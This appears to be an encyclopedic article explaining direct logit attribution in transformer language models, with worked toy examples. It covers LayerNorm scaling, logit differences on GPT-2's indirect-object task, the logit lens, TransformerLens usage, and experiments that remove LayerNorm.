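# Direct logit attribution and path-based attribution in transformers

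## The residual stream, logits and logit differences

Direct logit attribution explains a transformer language model's prediction by splitting it into contributions from the model's parts. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. Given a text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. The model computes the logits from a vector that is the sum of many vectors, each the output of one identifiable part. Direct logit attribution measures how much each of those vectors raises or lowers a chosen logit. Path-based attribution extends this to chains of parts in which the output of one feeds into another. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks.

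### One prompt through the model

A reader who sees "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" expects "Mary" next. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used sentences of this form in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study GPT-2 small, a decoder-only transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. Decoder-only means that at each position the model predicts the next token using only the tokens at that position and earlier ones.

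The model first splits the sentence into 14 tokens, here one for each word and one for the comma. For every token it looks up a vector of 768 numbers, the token embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps and updates at each token position.

Twelve layers then add to the stream, each in two stages. In the first stage, 12 attention heads run in parallel. At each position, a head takes a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones and adds the result to the stream. Only attention heads move information between positions, so the name "Mary", the second token, can influence the prediction at the final "to" only through them. In the second stage, an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix,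 applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream.

Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at the final position before layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell,h}$ for the output of head $h$, $b^{\ell}$ for a constant bias vector that the attention layer adds, and $m^{\ell}$ for the output of the MLP layer. Then

$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + \sum_h a^{\ell,h} + b^{\ell} + m^{\ell}.$$

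Applying this rule from the first layer to the last gives the final residual stream

$$x^{\text{final}} = e + p + \sum_{\ell}\Big(\sum_h a^{\ell,h} + b^{\ell} + m^{\ell}\Big),$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the last token, "to", and $p$ is its position vector. For GPT-2 small that makes 170 vectors: two embeddings, 144 head outputs, 12 attention biases and 12 MLP outputs. Anything that adds a vector to the stream in this way is a component.

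*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this additive structure the basis for analysing transformers. It describes the stream as a channel that all layers communicate through and that does no processing of its own. The sum is exact, but later terms depend on earlier ones. A head in layer 9 computes its output from a stream that already contains the output of layers 0 to 8 (layers and heads are numbered from zero), so a change to an early component usually changes many later terms.

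The sum over heads needs a short argument, because the usual description of attention hides it. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three matrices, which give a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long in GPT-2 small. The dot products of the current position's query with the keys at all permitted positions, after a softmax (the function defined below), become the head's attention pattern, a set of positive weights $A_j$ that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, $r^h = \sum_j A_j v_j^h$. Standard code stacks the 12 vectors $r^h$ into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a single output matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into 12 blocks of columns, one block per head:

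$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ \vdots \\ r^{12} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} & \cdots & W_O^{12} \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ \vdots \\ r^{12} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^{h}\, r^{h}.$$

This is block matrix multiplication, so it is exact. Each head outputs $a^h = W_O^h r^h$, and the attention layer sums these outputs. The same rewriting separates each head into two circuits. The query and key weights (the QK circuit) determine where the head attends, and the product $W_O^h W_V^h$ of its output and value weights (the OV circuit) determines what it moves from those positions.

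### Normalisation

One step complicates the picture. Heads and MLP layers do not receive the raw residual stream. The model normalises the vector before each of them, and does so once more after the last layer, just before it computes the logits. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which Ba and colleagues introduced in *Layer Normalization* (2016). For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries,

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2 .$$

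Here $\gamma$ (the gain) and $\beta$ (the bias) are vectors that the model learns in training, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a simpler version that drops the subtraction of the mean:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2 + \varepsilon}} .$$

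In their experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. The original transformer used LayerNorm, while some later models, such as Llama, use RMSNorm (*Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures*, 2025).

The vector $(4, 2, 0, 2)$ shows how LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ when gain, bias and $\varepsilon$ are ignored. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 2, and divides by the standard deviation, about 1.41, which gives $(1.41, 0, -1.41, 0)$. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, about 2.45, which gives $(1.63, 0.82, 0, 0.82)$. The two functions agree when the entries of a vector average zero.

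Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the gain are linear operations, but the division is not, because the divisor depends on the whole vector. Doubling $x$ also doubles the divisor, so $x + x$ has the same normalised form as $x$, not twice that form. So although the final stream is an exact sum of components, its normalised form is the sum of the separately normalised components only if they all share the same fixed divisor.

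### Logits and logit differences

After the final normalisation the model multiplies the vector, now written $\hat{x}$, by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row $w_t$ for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The logit of token $t$ is the dot product

$$z_t = w_t \cdot \hat{x},$$

plus a constant in models that have an output bias. The row $w_t$ is the unembedding direction of the token: the further $\hat{x}$ points along it, the higher the logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

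$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}} .$$

If every logit rises by the same constant $c$, the numerator and denominator of the softmax both gain a factor $e^c$, which cancels and leaves every probability unchanged. A single logit therefore has no absolute meaning. For example, a component that adds 5 to the logit of "Mary" doesn't make "Mary" more likely if it also adds 5 to every other logit.

The difference between two logits does not have this defect. Taking logarithms gives $\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_s e^{z_s}$, where the second term is the same for every token. It drops out of a subtraction:

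$$\log p_{\text{Mary}} - \log p_{\text{John}} = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}} .$$

TransformerLens is a software library that records and edits a model's internal activations. Its tutorial, *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, includes GPT-2 small's output for a nearly identical sentence, which opens with "After", names John before Mary and has a bottle of milk in place of the drink. The model assigns "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, and "John" a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.54%. The logit difference is 2.74, which matches the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities (about 15.4).

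Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification. They built their sentences from 15 templates, filled with random single-token names, places and objects, so each possible answer has a single logit. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name, or a typical probability ratio of about 35 to 1, and it ranked the correct name above the other in 99.3% of cases. They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because success is easy to score and the prompts vary in controlled ways.

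The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%, though, much lower than the 99.3% figure might suggest. The rest of the probability goes to the wrong name and to every other continuation, such as "the" or "them". The logit difference ignores everything except the two names. If a head raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, a name becomes more likely relative to an article, but the logit difference does not change. This makes the logit difference useful for studying how the model picks between the two names, because it excludes whatever leads the model to predict a name at all, but it would be the wrong measure for studying why the model produces a name there.

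Part of the logit difference can also not depend on the prompt at all. In GPT-2 small, according to the TransformerLens tutorial, the bias of the final LayerNorm alone raises the logit of "John" by 1 relative to "Mary". The tutorial therefore uses pairs of prompts, with "Mary" as the right answer in one and "John" in the other, so that this constant preference cancels in the average. The mean logit difference on the tutorial's eight prompts is 3.55, close to the figure of Wang and colleagues, but individual prompts range from 1.72 to 5.77.

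### Direct, indirect and total effect

A component, such as a head in layer 9, can influence the logit difference in two ways. The direct effect comes from the component's output vector itself, which the residual stream carries unchanged to the end of the model, where it enters the dot product with the unembedding directions. The indirect effect comes through later heads and MLP layers, which take the vector as part of their input and write something different as a result. The total effect is the two together.

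Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, puts the split into one line. Leaving out the final normalisation, the logits are $W_U(a + R(a))$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, $a$ is the head's output and $R(a)$ is the computation that follows it. To turn this into an effect on the logit difference, let $u = w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}$ and replace $a$ by some other vector $a'$, which may be zero, an average over many prompts or the same head's output on another prompt. The logit difference then falls by

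$$\underbrace{u \cdot (a - a')}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{u \cdot \big(R(a) - R(a')\big)}_{\text{indirect}} .$$

Direct logit attribution computes the direct term, which needs no second run of the model. The indirect term requires the model to recompute everything after the change, and it can be large and of either sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head's vector contributes 2.0 to the logit difference, and that deleting it causes a later head to contribute 1.5 more than before. The direct effect is 2.0, but the total effect is only 0.5. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports this kind of compensation between attention layers. No layers follow the last MLP layer, so its direct and total effects are equal apart from the final normalisation.

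In GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer shows the opposite mismatch, with a small direct effect and a large total effect. In TransformerLens's layer-by-layer split of the logit difference on eight prompts, nearly all of the difference comes from attention layers and little from MLP layers. Yet when Wang and colleagues replaced the first MLP layer's output with an average, the logit difference changed sign, so the wrong name got the higher logit. The eleven later layers compute their outputs from a residual stream that includes this MLP layer's output, so replacing it also changes what they add to the logits.

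Wang and colleagues include routes through later MLP layers in a head's direct effect on the logits and exclude only routes through other heads. Under the stricter definition above, a route through any later head or MLP layer is indirect. Their value for a head's direct effect can therefore differ from the dot product $u \cdot (a - a')$, even for the same head and the same replacement.

### The logit lens

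Applying the unembedding at intermediate layers predates direct logit attribution. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described the "logit lens" in a post titled *interpreting GPT*. The method takes the whole residual stream after an intermediate layer, normalises it and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a full set of logits for each layer.

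In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, the earliest layers gave nonsense or crude predictions of the right part of speech. Later layers moved gradually towards the final prediction, often coming close well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an intermediate layer predicted "oreceptor", while the final prediction was "oregressive". The convergence was not always gradual, however. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers. A Bau Lab course page gives a smoother example, where the predicted continuation of "Miles Davis plays the" changes from "thing" to "jazz", then "horn", then "trumpet".

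The architecture doesn't guarantee that this works. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same function, which would make the intermediate readings meaningless. He attributes the method's success on GPT-2 to residual connections, which make it easy to leave a vector unchanged, and to a training penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

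The lens shows at which layer the answer appears in the name task. TransformerLens tracked the logit difference through GPT-2 small and found that the model could not tell the names apart until layer 7. The attention part of layer 9 added almost all of the final difference, and later layers reduced it somewhat. But a reading of the whole stream combines everything written up to that point, so it does not show which of the 12 heads in layer 9 were responsible.

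Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the logit lens as an earlier use of the same linear structure, but argue that the stream is not the fundamental object to study, since it is only the sum of the outputs of many heads and neurons. They therefore connect each term of the sum to the logits separately, which leads to attribution. If every logit lens reading uses the same normalisation divisor, the two approaches agree, because the reading after a layer minus the reading before it equals that layer's direct contribution. An attention layer's output is itself a sum, so its contribution divides further into one number for each head, plus one for the bias.

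## Computing direct logit attribution

Only the division in the final LayerNorm prevents an exact split of the logits into contributions from each component. Treating the divisor as a fixed number makes the split exact. A single recorded run of the model provides that number and the output of every component.

### The formula

Let $x = \sum_c c$ be the final residual stream at the last position, where $c$ runs over the components, and let $a$ and $b$ be two candidate next tokens. Subtracting the mean of a vector's entries is the same as multiplying the vector by the centring matrix

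$$P = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $d$ ones. Write $s = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}$ for the divisor that the final LayerNorm computed for $x$ in the recorded run. This is the frozen scale. The normalised stream is

$$\hat{x} = \gamma \odot \frac{Px}{s} + \beta .$$

With $u = w_a - w_b$ for the difference between the two unembedding directions, and $k_a$ and $k_b$ for the output biases of the two tokens (zero in GPT-2), the logit difference is

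$$z_a - z_b = u \cdot \hat{x} + k_a - k_b = \frac{(\gamma \odot u) \cdot Px}{s} + u \cdot \beta + k_a - k_b .$$

The gain has moved from the stream to $u$, because multiplying either vector entry by entry gives the same dot product. Since $P$ is linear, $Px$ is the sum of the vectors $Pc$, and therefore

$$z_a - z_b = \sum_c \underbrace{\frac{(\gamma \odot u) \cdot Pc}{s}}_{\text{share of } c} + \; u \cdot \beta + (k_a - k_b).$$

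The term under the brace is the direct logit attribution of component $c$. The remaining terms are constants that depend on the two tokens but not on the rest of the prompt. Because $s$ is the divisor the model actually used, the attributions and constants add up exactly to the logit difference, apart from rounding error. For a model with RMSNorm, $P$ and $\beta$ drop out and $s$ becomes the root mean square.

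### A four-component example

An example model has four components that write to a residual stream with four entries. It has a gain of one everywhere, no biases, $\varepsilon = 0$ and $u = (1, 0, 0, -1)$.

| Component | Output | Dot product with $u$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Head A | (2, 0, 0, −2) | 4 | 2 |
| Head B | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | −2 | −1 |
| MLP | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 | 0.5 |
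| Sum | (2, −2, 2, −2) | 4 | 2 |

Every output has a mean of zero, so centring changes nothing. The squares of the summed stream's entries average 4, so $s = 2$. Halving the dot products gives the shares. As a check, the normalised stream is $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, and its dot product with $u$ is 2.

Head A's share equals the entire logit difference, but only because the embedding and the MLP together contribute 1.0, which cancels head B's −1. As percentages of the total, the shares are 25% for the embedding, 100% for head A, −50% for head B and 25% for the MLP. Percentages grow without limit as the total approaches zero, so shares in logit units are easier to compare across prompts.

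All four components must use the divisor of the whole stream. Applying LayerNorm to each output separately would give 1.41, 2.83, −2 and 1.41, which add up to 3.66 instead of 2.

### Folding normalisation into the unembedding

The gain, the bias and the centring are the same for every prompt, so software can build them into the unembedding once. For each token $t$, define

$$w'_t = P(\gamma \odot w_t), \qquad k'_t = k_t + w_t \cdot \beta .$$

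Then $z_t = w'_t \cdot x / s + k'_t$, and a component's share is $(w'_a - w'_b) \cdot c / s$. The matrix $P$ can move from the stream to the weights because it is symmetric. Elhage and colleagues note that layer normalisation merges into the adjacent weights up to a variable scaling. This scaling is the division by $s$, and no fixed matrix can absorb it because $s$ differs between prompts and positions.

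TransformerLens applies the same procedure to every LayerNorm in a model. Its notes, *further comments*, explain geometrically that subtracting the mean removes the part of the vector along the direction $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$. Every component that reads from the stream does so through a LayerNorm, so the model never uses that direction, and the stream effectively has one dimension fewer. The library can therefore centre the weights that write to the stream without changing any prediction. RMSNorm keeps the mean, so for models that use it, the *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* documentation prescribes folding only the gain.

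Forgetting to fold the gain into $u$ gives wrong shares. Suppose the gain in the example were $(2, 1, 1, 1)$. The correct direction would be $\gamma \odot u = (2, 0, 0, -1)$, the shares would be 1, 3, −1.5 and 0.5, and the logit difference would be 3. Using the unfolded $u$ would still give the old shares, which total 2.

This mistake is easier to make in TransformerLens 3, which keeps a model's original weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Earlier versions folded and centred the weights whenever they loaded a model. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, direct logit attribution on the raw weights gives wrong results. The library's attribution function centres and divides each component but doesn't multiply by the gain, so the gain must already be folded into the unembedding.

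Another of these loading options shifts attribution between components. In GPT-2, each head's value vectors include a constant bias. Attention weights sum to one, so this bias adds the same vector to the residual stream wherever the head attends. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documentation describes how the library moves these constant vectors from the heads to the attention layer's bias. The model's output doesn't change, but if a head's constant vector had contributed 0.3 to a logit difference, the head's share falls by 0.3 and the layer bias's share rises by the same amount. Two people can therefore correctly report different numbers for the same head on the same prompt if only one of them used this option.

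### From a recorded run to a list of shares

The whole calculation takes six steps. The function names come from TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* documentation and its companion page on the model class.

1. Load the model and fold the normalisation weights into the unembedding.
2. Run the prompt with `run_with_cache`, which stores the component outputs and the divisor of each normalisation layer.
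3. Collect the components. `decompose_resid` returns the embeddings and one vector per attention or MLP layer, `stack_head_results` returns one vector per head, and `get_full_resid_decomposition` returns everything, including the biases.
4. Look up the two folded unembedding directions with `tokens_to_residual_directions` and subtract one from the other.
5. Centre each component and divide it by the frozen scale with `apply_ln_to_stack`, then take its dot product with the direction from step 4.
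6. Add up the shares and the constant terms, and compare the result with the logit difference that the model produced.

The function `logit_attrs` performs steps 4 and 5. For GPT-2 small, the layer-by-layer split has 26 entries: two embeddings, 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers. The full split has 159 entries if each MLP layer stays whole, because the library sums the 12 attention biases into one entry.

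In the final check, the component shares may not add up to the logit difference. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) shows that `logit_attrs` leaves out the unembedding bias, which is where folding puts the term $u \cdot \beta$. In GPT-2 small, this term is the constant preference of about 1 for "John", so on the prompt with a logit difference of 2.74 for "Mary", the shares add up to about 3.74. The shares of the heads alone will not add up to the logit difference either, because they leave out the embeddings, MLP layers and biases. `stack_head_results` has an option that appends everything else as a single remainder.

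Attributions can sum to the correct total and still be misread, as the documentation's own example shows. It attributes the prediction "road" after "Why did the chicken cross the" in a small model with eight layers, producing a table with 10 rows (two embeddings and eight attention layers) and a column for each of seven positions, including a start marker. The code finds the largest entry in the whole table and prints "3_attn_out", the label of an attention layer. But the search returns the entry's index in the flattened table, counted row by row, and the code uses it as a row number. Since "3_attn_out" is the sixth label, the largest entry is the sixth in the table, which belongs to the token embedding at "cross". The printed label therefore names the wrong component. The entry is also at the wrong position, since the model predicts "road" only after the following "the". Selecting the final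 position before searching avoids both problems.

For the logit lens, TransformerLens computes a new divisor each time it applies the final normalisation to an intermediate stream, whereas `logit_attrs` uses the single recorded divisor. The change in lens logits from one layer to the next therefore does not generally equal the attribution to that layer.

### Choosing what to explain

The direction $u$ determines what the attribution measures, and changing it can reverse the sign of a component's attribution. Suppose the toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens: "Mary" with unembedding direction $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, "John" with $(0, 0, 0, 1)$ and "the" with $(0, 0, 1, 0)$. Their logits are 1, −1 and 1. Four choices of $u$ then give four different attributions of the prediction to the same four outputs.

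| Component | Mary − John | Mary − the | Mary alone | Mary, mean-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Head A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head B | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| MLP | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

The MLP layer's contribution, $(0, 0, 1, -1)$, raises the logit of "Mary" relative to that of "John", lowers it relative to that of "the", and has no effect on the logit of "Mary" alone.

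The column for "Mary" alone still counts anything that raises every logit equally. Mean-centring corrects this by subtracting the average unembedding direction $\bar{w}$ over the vocabulary, so the direction becomes $w_{\text{Mary}} - \bar{w}$. (The matrix $P$ does something else: it centres one vector over its own entries.) With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary,

$$w_a - \bar{w} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t} (w_a - w_t),$$

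so a mean-centred attribution is the average of the attributions against every token, including $a$ itself. For a logit difference the choice makes no difference, because $\bar{w}$ cancels.

The average gives each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens equal weight, however unlikely it is. A component can therefore have a large mean-centred share and still do little to separate the answer from plausible alternatives. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found such heads in *Summing Up The Facts*, which studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the language model Pythia-2.8b. Some heads, which they call relation heads, attend to the words that ask for a country and raise the logits of many countries by similar amounts, largely regardless of the landmark. Such a head contributes to "Italy" when measured against the vocabulary average, but its contribution nearly disappears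 when measured against "Spain".

Chughtai and colleagues criticise work on the name task for neglecting how the model comes to predict a name at all, though they accept the narrower question as valid if the restriction is explicit. In factual recall, using a wrong country as the contrast token would have hidden one of the mechanisms they report. This is a good reason to try several contrast tokens, or to look at a component's effect on all tokens, as the TransformerLens documentation advises.

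### Averaging over prompts

Attributions on one prompt can reflect accidents of wording, so researchers usually average them. For $N$ prompts with folded weights, the mean share of a component is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{u_i \cdot c_i}{s_i},$$

where each prompt $i$ has its own output $c_i$, its own frozen scale $s_i$ and its own direction $u_i$, from the wrong name to the right one. The sum is exact on every prompt, so the mean shares and mean constants add up exactly to the mean logit difference.

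Dividing by each prompt's scale before averaging can give a different result from averaging first. If a component's dot product is 4 on each of two prompts whose scales are 2 and 4, its shares are 2 and 1, with a mean of 1.5. Averaging the dot products and scales before dividing gives $4/3$, or about 1.33. Chughtai and colleagues cite this dependence on the scale as one reason a head's attribution varies between prompts even when the head does much the same thing on each.

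The TransformerLens tutorial uses pairs of prompts in which the two names swap roles. The direction $u$ changes sign between the two prompts, so the term $u \cdot \beta$ cancels exactly. The biases of the attention layers also write the same vector on both prompts, but their contributions cancel only approximately because the two runs have different scales.

An average can still hide opposite behaviour on different prompts. A head with a share of 3 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half has the same mean as a head with a share of 1 on all of them. Plotting the share for each prompt distinguishes the two heads.

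### Zero or the average as a baseline

With the scale frozen, a component's share is the amount by which the logit difference would fall if the component wrote the zero vector and nothing else changed. But few components ever write zero. A head may write a large vector that is nearly the same on every prompt, and the comparison with zero will then give it a large share even on prompts where it does nothing specific.

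The alternative is to subtract the component's average output $\bar{c}$ over a set of reference prompts. With folded weights the share becomes

$$\frac{u \cdot (c - \bar{c})}{s},$$

which measures how far the component departed from its usual behaviour. Suppose head A in the example writes $(1, 0, 0, -1)$ on average. Its share drops from 2 to 1. If the MLP layer writes $(0, 0, 1, -1)$ on every prompt, its share drops from 0.5 to 0. The total has to change as well: the new shares add up to the logit difference minus the constant terms and minus $u \cdot \bar{x} / s$, the contribution of the average stream $\bar{x}$. The constant that the library moves out of each head along with its value bias is a small part of what this subtraction removes.

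Subtracting a component's average output makes its attribution depend on the reference prompts used to compute the average. For example, a head might copy the correct name, "Mary", from the prompt. If the answers to the reference prompts are many different names, the average contains little of the "Mary" signal, so the head keeps most of its attribution. If the answer to every reference prompt is "Mary", the average contains the signal the head adds, and subtracting it removes most of the attribution. A zero baseline avoids this dependence but includes the part of each component's output that is the same on every prompt.

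### Attribution and intervention

An exact total confirms that nothing was left out, but not that the division into components is the right one, because any set of vectors that adds up to $x$ gives shares with the same total. In the example, moving the vector $(1, 0, 0, -1)$ from head A to the embedding changes head A's share from 2 to 1 and the embedding's from 0.5 to 1.5, while the total stays at 2. The usual division is better justified than this arbitrary one because heads and MLP layers are separate computations that an experimenter can record and alter.

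The shares do not predict the effect of changing a component's output either. If head B, whose share is −1, were deleted and the other outputs stayed the same, the logit difference would rise from 2 to 2.68 rather than 3, because the final LayerNorm would compute a new divisor, 2.24. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small closes this gap between a head's attribution and its direct effect. The shares also leave out head B's indirect effect through any later layer.

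The sum leaves out component outputs at earlier positions. Each of the 14 tokens in the name sentence has its own residual stream, and the formula splits only the stream at the last position. A head's output at the position of "Mary" therefore does not directly contribute to the prediction after "to", even if a later head reads that output and copies the name from it.

Direct logit attribution needs only one run per prompt to compute each head's share of the logit for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, while deleting the heads one at a time would take another 144 runs. Researchers can therefore use attribution to find the heads that write towards the answer, then delete those heads to test what happens without them.

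## Final normalisation, output softmax and architectural variants

In the four-component example, the effect of deleting head B differs from its attribution because the final normalisation recomputes its divisor after the deletion. Similar discrepancies arise wherever a nonlinear function comes between the components' outputs and the prediction. GPT-2 has two such functions, the final LayerNorm and the softmax, and newer architectures add others.

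### Frozen and recomputed scale

The attributions all use the divisor 2, but each deletion gives the model a different stream to normalise, and so a different divisor.

| Deleted component | Attribution | New divisor | New logit difference | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Head A | 2 | 1.41 | 0 | 2 |
| Head B | −1 | 2.24 | 2.68 | −0.68 |
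| MLP | 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 2 | | | 1.52 |

The falls add up to about 1.52, so they do not split the logit difference of 2. A short formula relates them to the attributions. Let $z$ be the logit difference without its constant terms, $D_c$ the attribution of component $c$, and $r_c = s/s'_c$ the old divisor over the new one. Then

$$\text{fall} = r_c\, D_c + (1 - r_c)\, z .$$

If the deletion leaves the divisor unchanged, $r_c = 1$ and the fall equals the attribution. Otherwise the new divisor also rescales everything that remains. The MLP layer's output points partly along the stream, so deleting it shrinks the divisor from 2 to 1.58. The remaining 1.5 grows to 1.90, which makes up for most of the lost 0.5. This rescaling contributes to self-repair, in which a model offsets part of the damage from an ablation. Head B's output is perpendicular to the stream, so deleting it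 lengthens the stream and increases the divisor. Head A's attribution equals the entire logit difference, so deleting it leaves nothing to rescale and the fall equals the attribution.

Taking derivatives through the normalisation does not restore the sum. If a component shrinks by a very small fraction, the logit difference falls by that fraction of

$$D_c - z\,\frac{Px \cdot Pc}{\lVert Px \rVert^2},$$

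ignoring $\varepsilon$. In the example this gives 0 for the embedding, 1 for head A, −1 for head B and 0 for the MLP layer, a total of zero. The total is always zero, because shrinking every component by the same fraction leaves the normalised stream unchanged. Attributions with a frozen scale therefore describe how the recorded logit difference is made up, while a recomputed scale is needed to predict what the model would output without a component.

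The distinction also affects how components rank. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score attention heads by projecting their outputs onto the unembedding direction of the answer, without applying the final normalisation. They treat this as an approximation and argue that the final rescaling does not change the ranking of heads at a given step. That is true of the shared divisor, but the gain can change the ranking because it weights the entries of the stream differently. With the gain of $(2, 1, 1, 1)$ from the earlier example, the embedding has twice the attribution of the MLP layer, whereas without the gain they tie.

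The argument also does not extend to the effects of deletion, because $r_c$ differs between components. In another model with the same logit difference and divisor, a component might have an attribution of only 0.2. If deleting it raised the divisor from 2 to 2.1, the logit difference would fall by 0.29, compared with 0.10 for the MLP layer above, whose attribution is 0.5.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

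In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni and colleagues measured this discrepancy in GPT-2 small and built versions of GPT-2 without it. They replaced the divisor in every LayerNorm with a constant, the average divisor over the tokens of a training batch, and left the rest of LayerNorm in place.

Replacing every divisor at once ruined the model, so they replaced the divisors one LayerNorm at a time while fine-tuning the model (training it further) on OpenWebText, a collection of web text. After each replacement, they gave the model a fixed number of steps to recover. They started with the LayerNorms before the MLP layers, then moved to those before the attention layers, and left the final LayerNorm for last. Within each attention layer, they treated the input to the queries and keys separately from the input to the values. An extra term in the training loss penalised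 differences in scale between token positions. An early version without this term worked on GPT-2 small but failed on the larger models.

Cross-entropy loss measures the drop in performance. It is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. The table gives this loss for The Pile, a large text collection, excluding sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

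| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 300 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 medium | 500 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 large | 600 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm has a loss 0.025 higher than the original, so its typical probability for the correct token is about 2.5% lower. For GPT-2 medium, it is about 9% lower. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the models that kept LayerNorm. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original. Its median loss was close to the original's (1.09 against 1.01), so the high average came from a small number of sequences on which the model was extremely confident and wrong.

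To test direct logit attribution, the researchers used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile and computed two numbers for every attention head in GPT-2 small. One was the head's attribution to the logit of the correct next token, with the divisor from the recorded run. The other was its direct effect, for which they subtracted the head's output from the final stream, applied LayerNorm with a new divisor and took the fall in the logit. They summarised the mismatch as

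$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{mean of } |\text{attribution} - \text{direct effect}|}{\text{mean of } |\text{direct effect}|}.$$

The attribution error was 49% in the original model (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%), 58% after ordinary fine-tuning (39% to 75%), and 0% without LayerNorm. The two intervals overlap widely, so the experiment does not establish that ordinary fine-tuning makes attribution less accurate.

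The zero follows from the algebra, since a constant divisor makes the two formulas identical, and the measurement confirms that the code implements them correctly. The result applies only to the new model. Baroni and colleagues report that the models without LayerNorm have similar internals to the originals but advise caution in substituting one for the other. The gain in accuracy did not extend to attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of activation patching, on the same models.

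### What the 49% says about ranking heads

Researchers mostly use attribution to decide which heads to examine, so the order of the heads matters more to them than the exact numbers. The error measure does not capture order. If every attribution were half the direct effect, the error would be 50% but the ranking would be perfect. Baroni and colleagues saw no consistent proportion between attribution and direct effect across samples, which is evidence against uniform halving, but they did not compare the rankings.

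Measuring a single logit probably makes the error larger than measuring a logit difference would. By the formula above, the attribution exceeds the fall by $(1 - r_c)(D_c - z)$, where $z$ is now whatever quantity the attribution explains. A logit is often much larger than a head's share of it. Suppose a head has an attribution of 0.2 and deleting it lowers the divisor by half a percent. If the logit is 18, as for "Mary" in the tutorial prompt, the actual fall is only 0.11. If the quantity is a logit difference of 3, the fall is 0.19, close to the attribution. The 49% therefore does not carry over to the name task, where the measure is a logit difference.

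When two heads have similar attributions, recomputing the scale allows their direct effects to be compared with little computation. For each head, this requires subtracting its output from the recorded final stream, normalising the result and taking one dot product, without rerunning the layers.

### Confidence neurons

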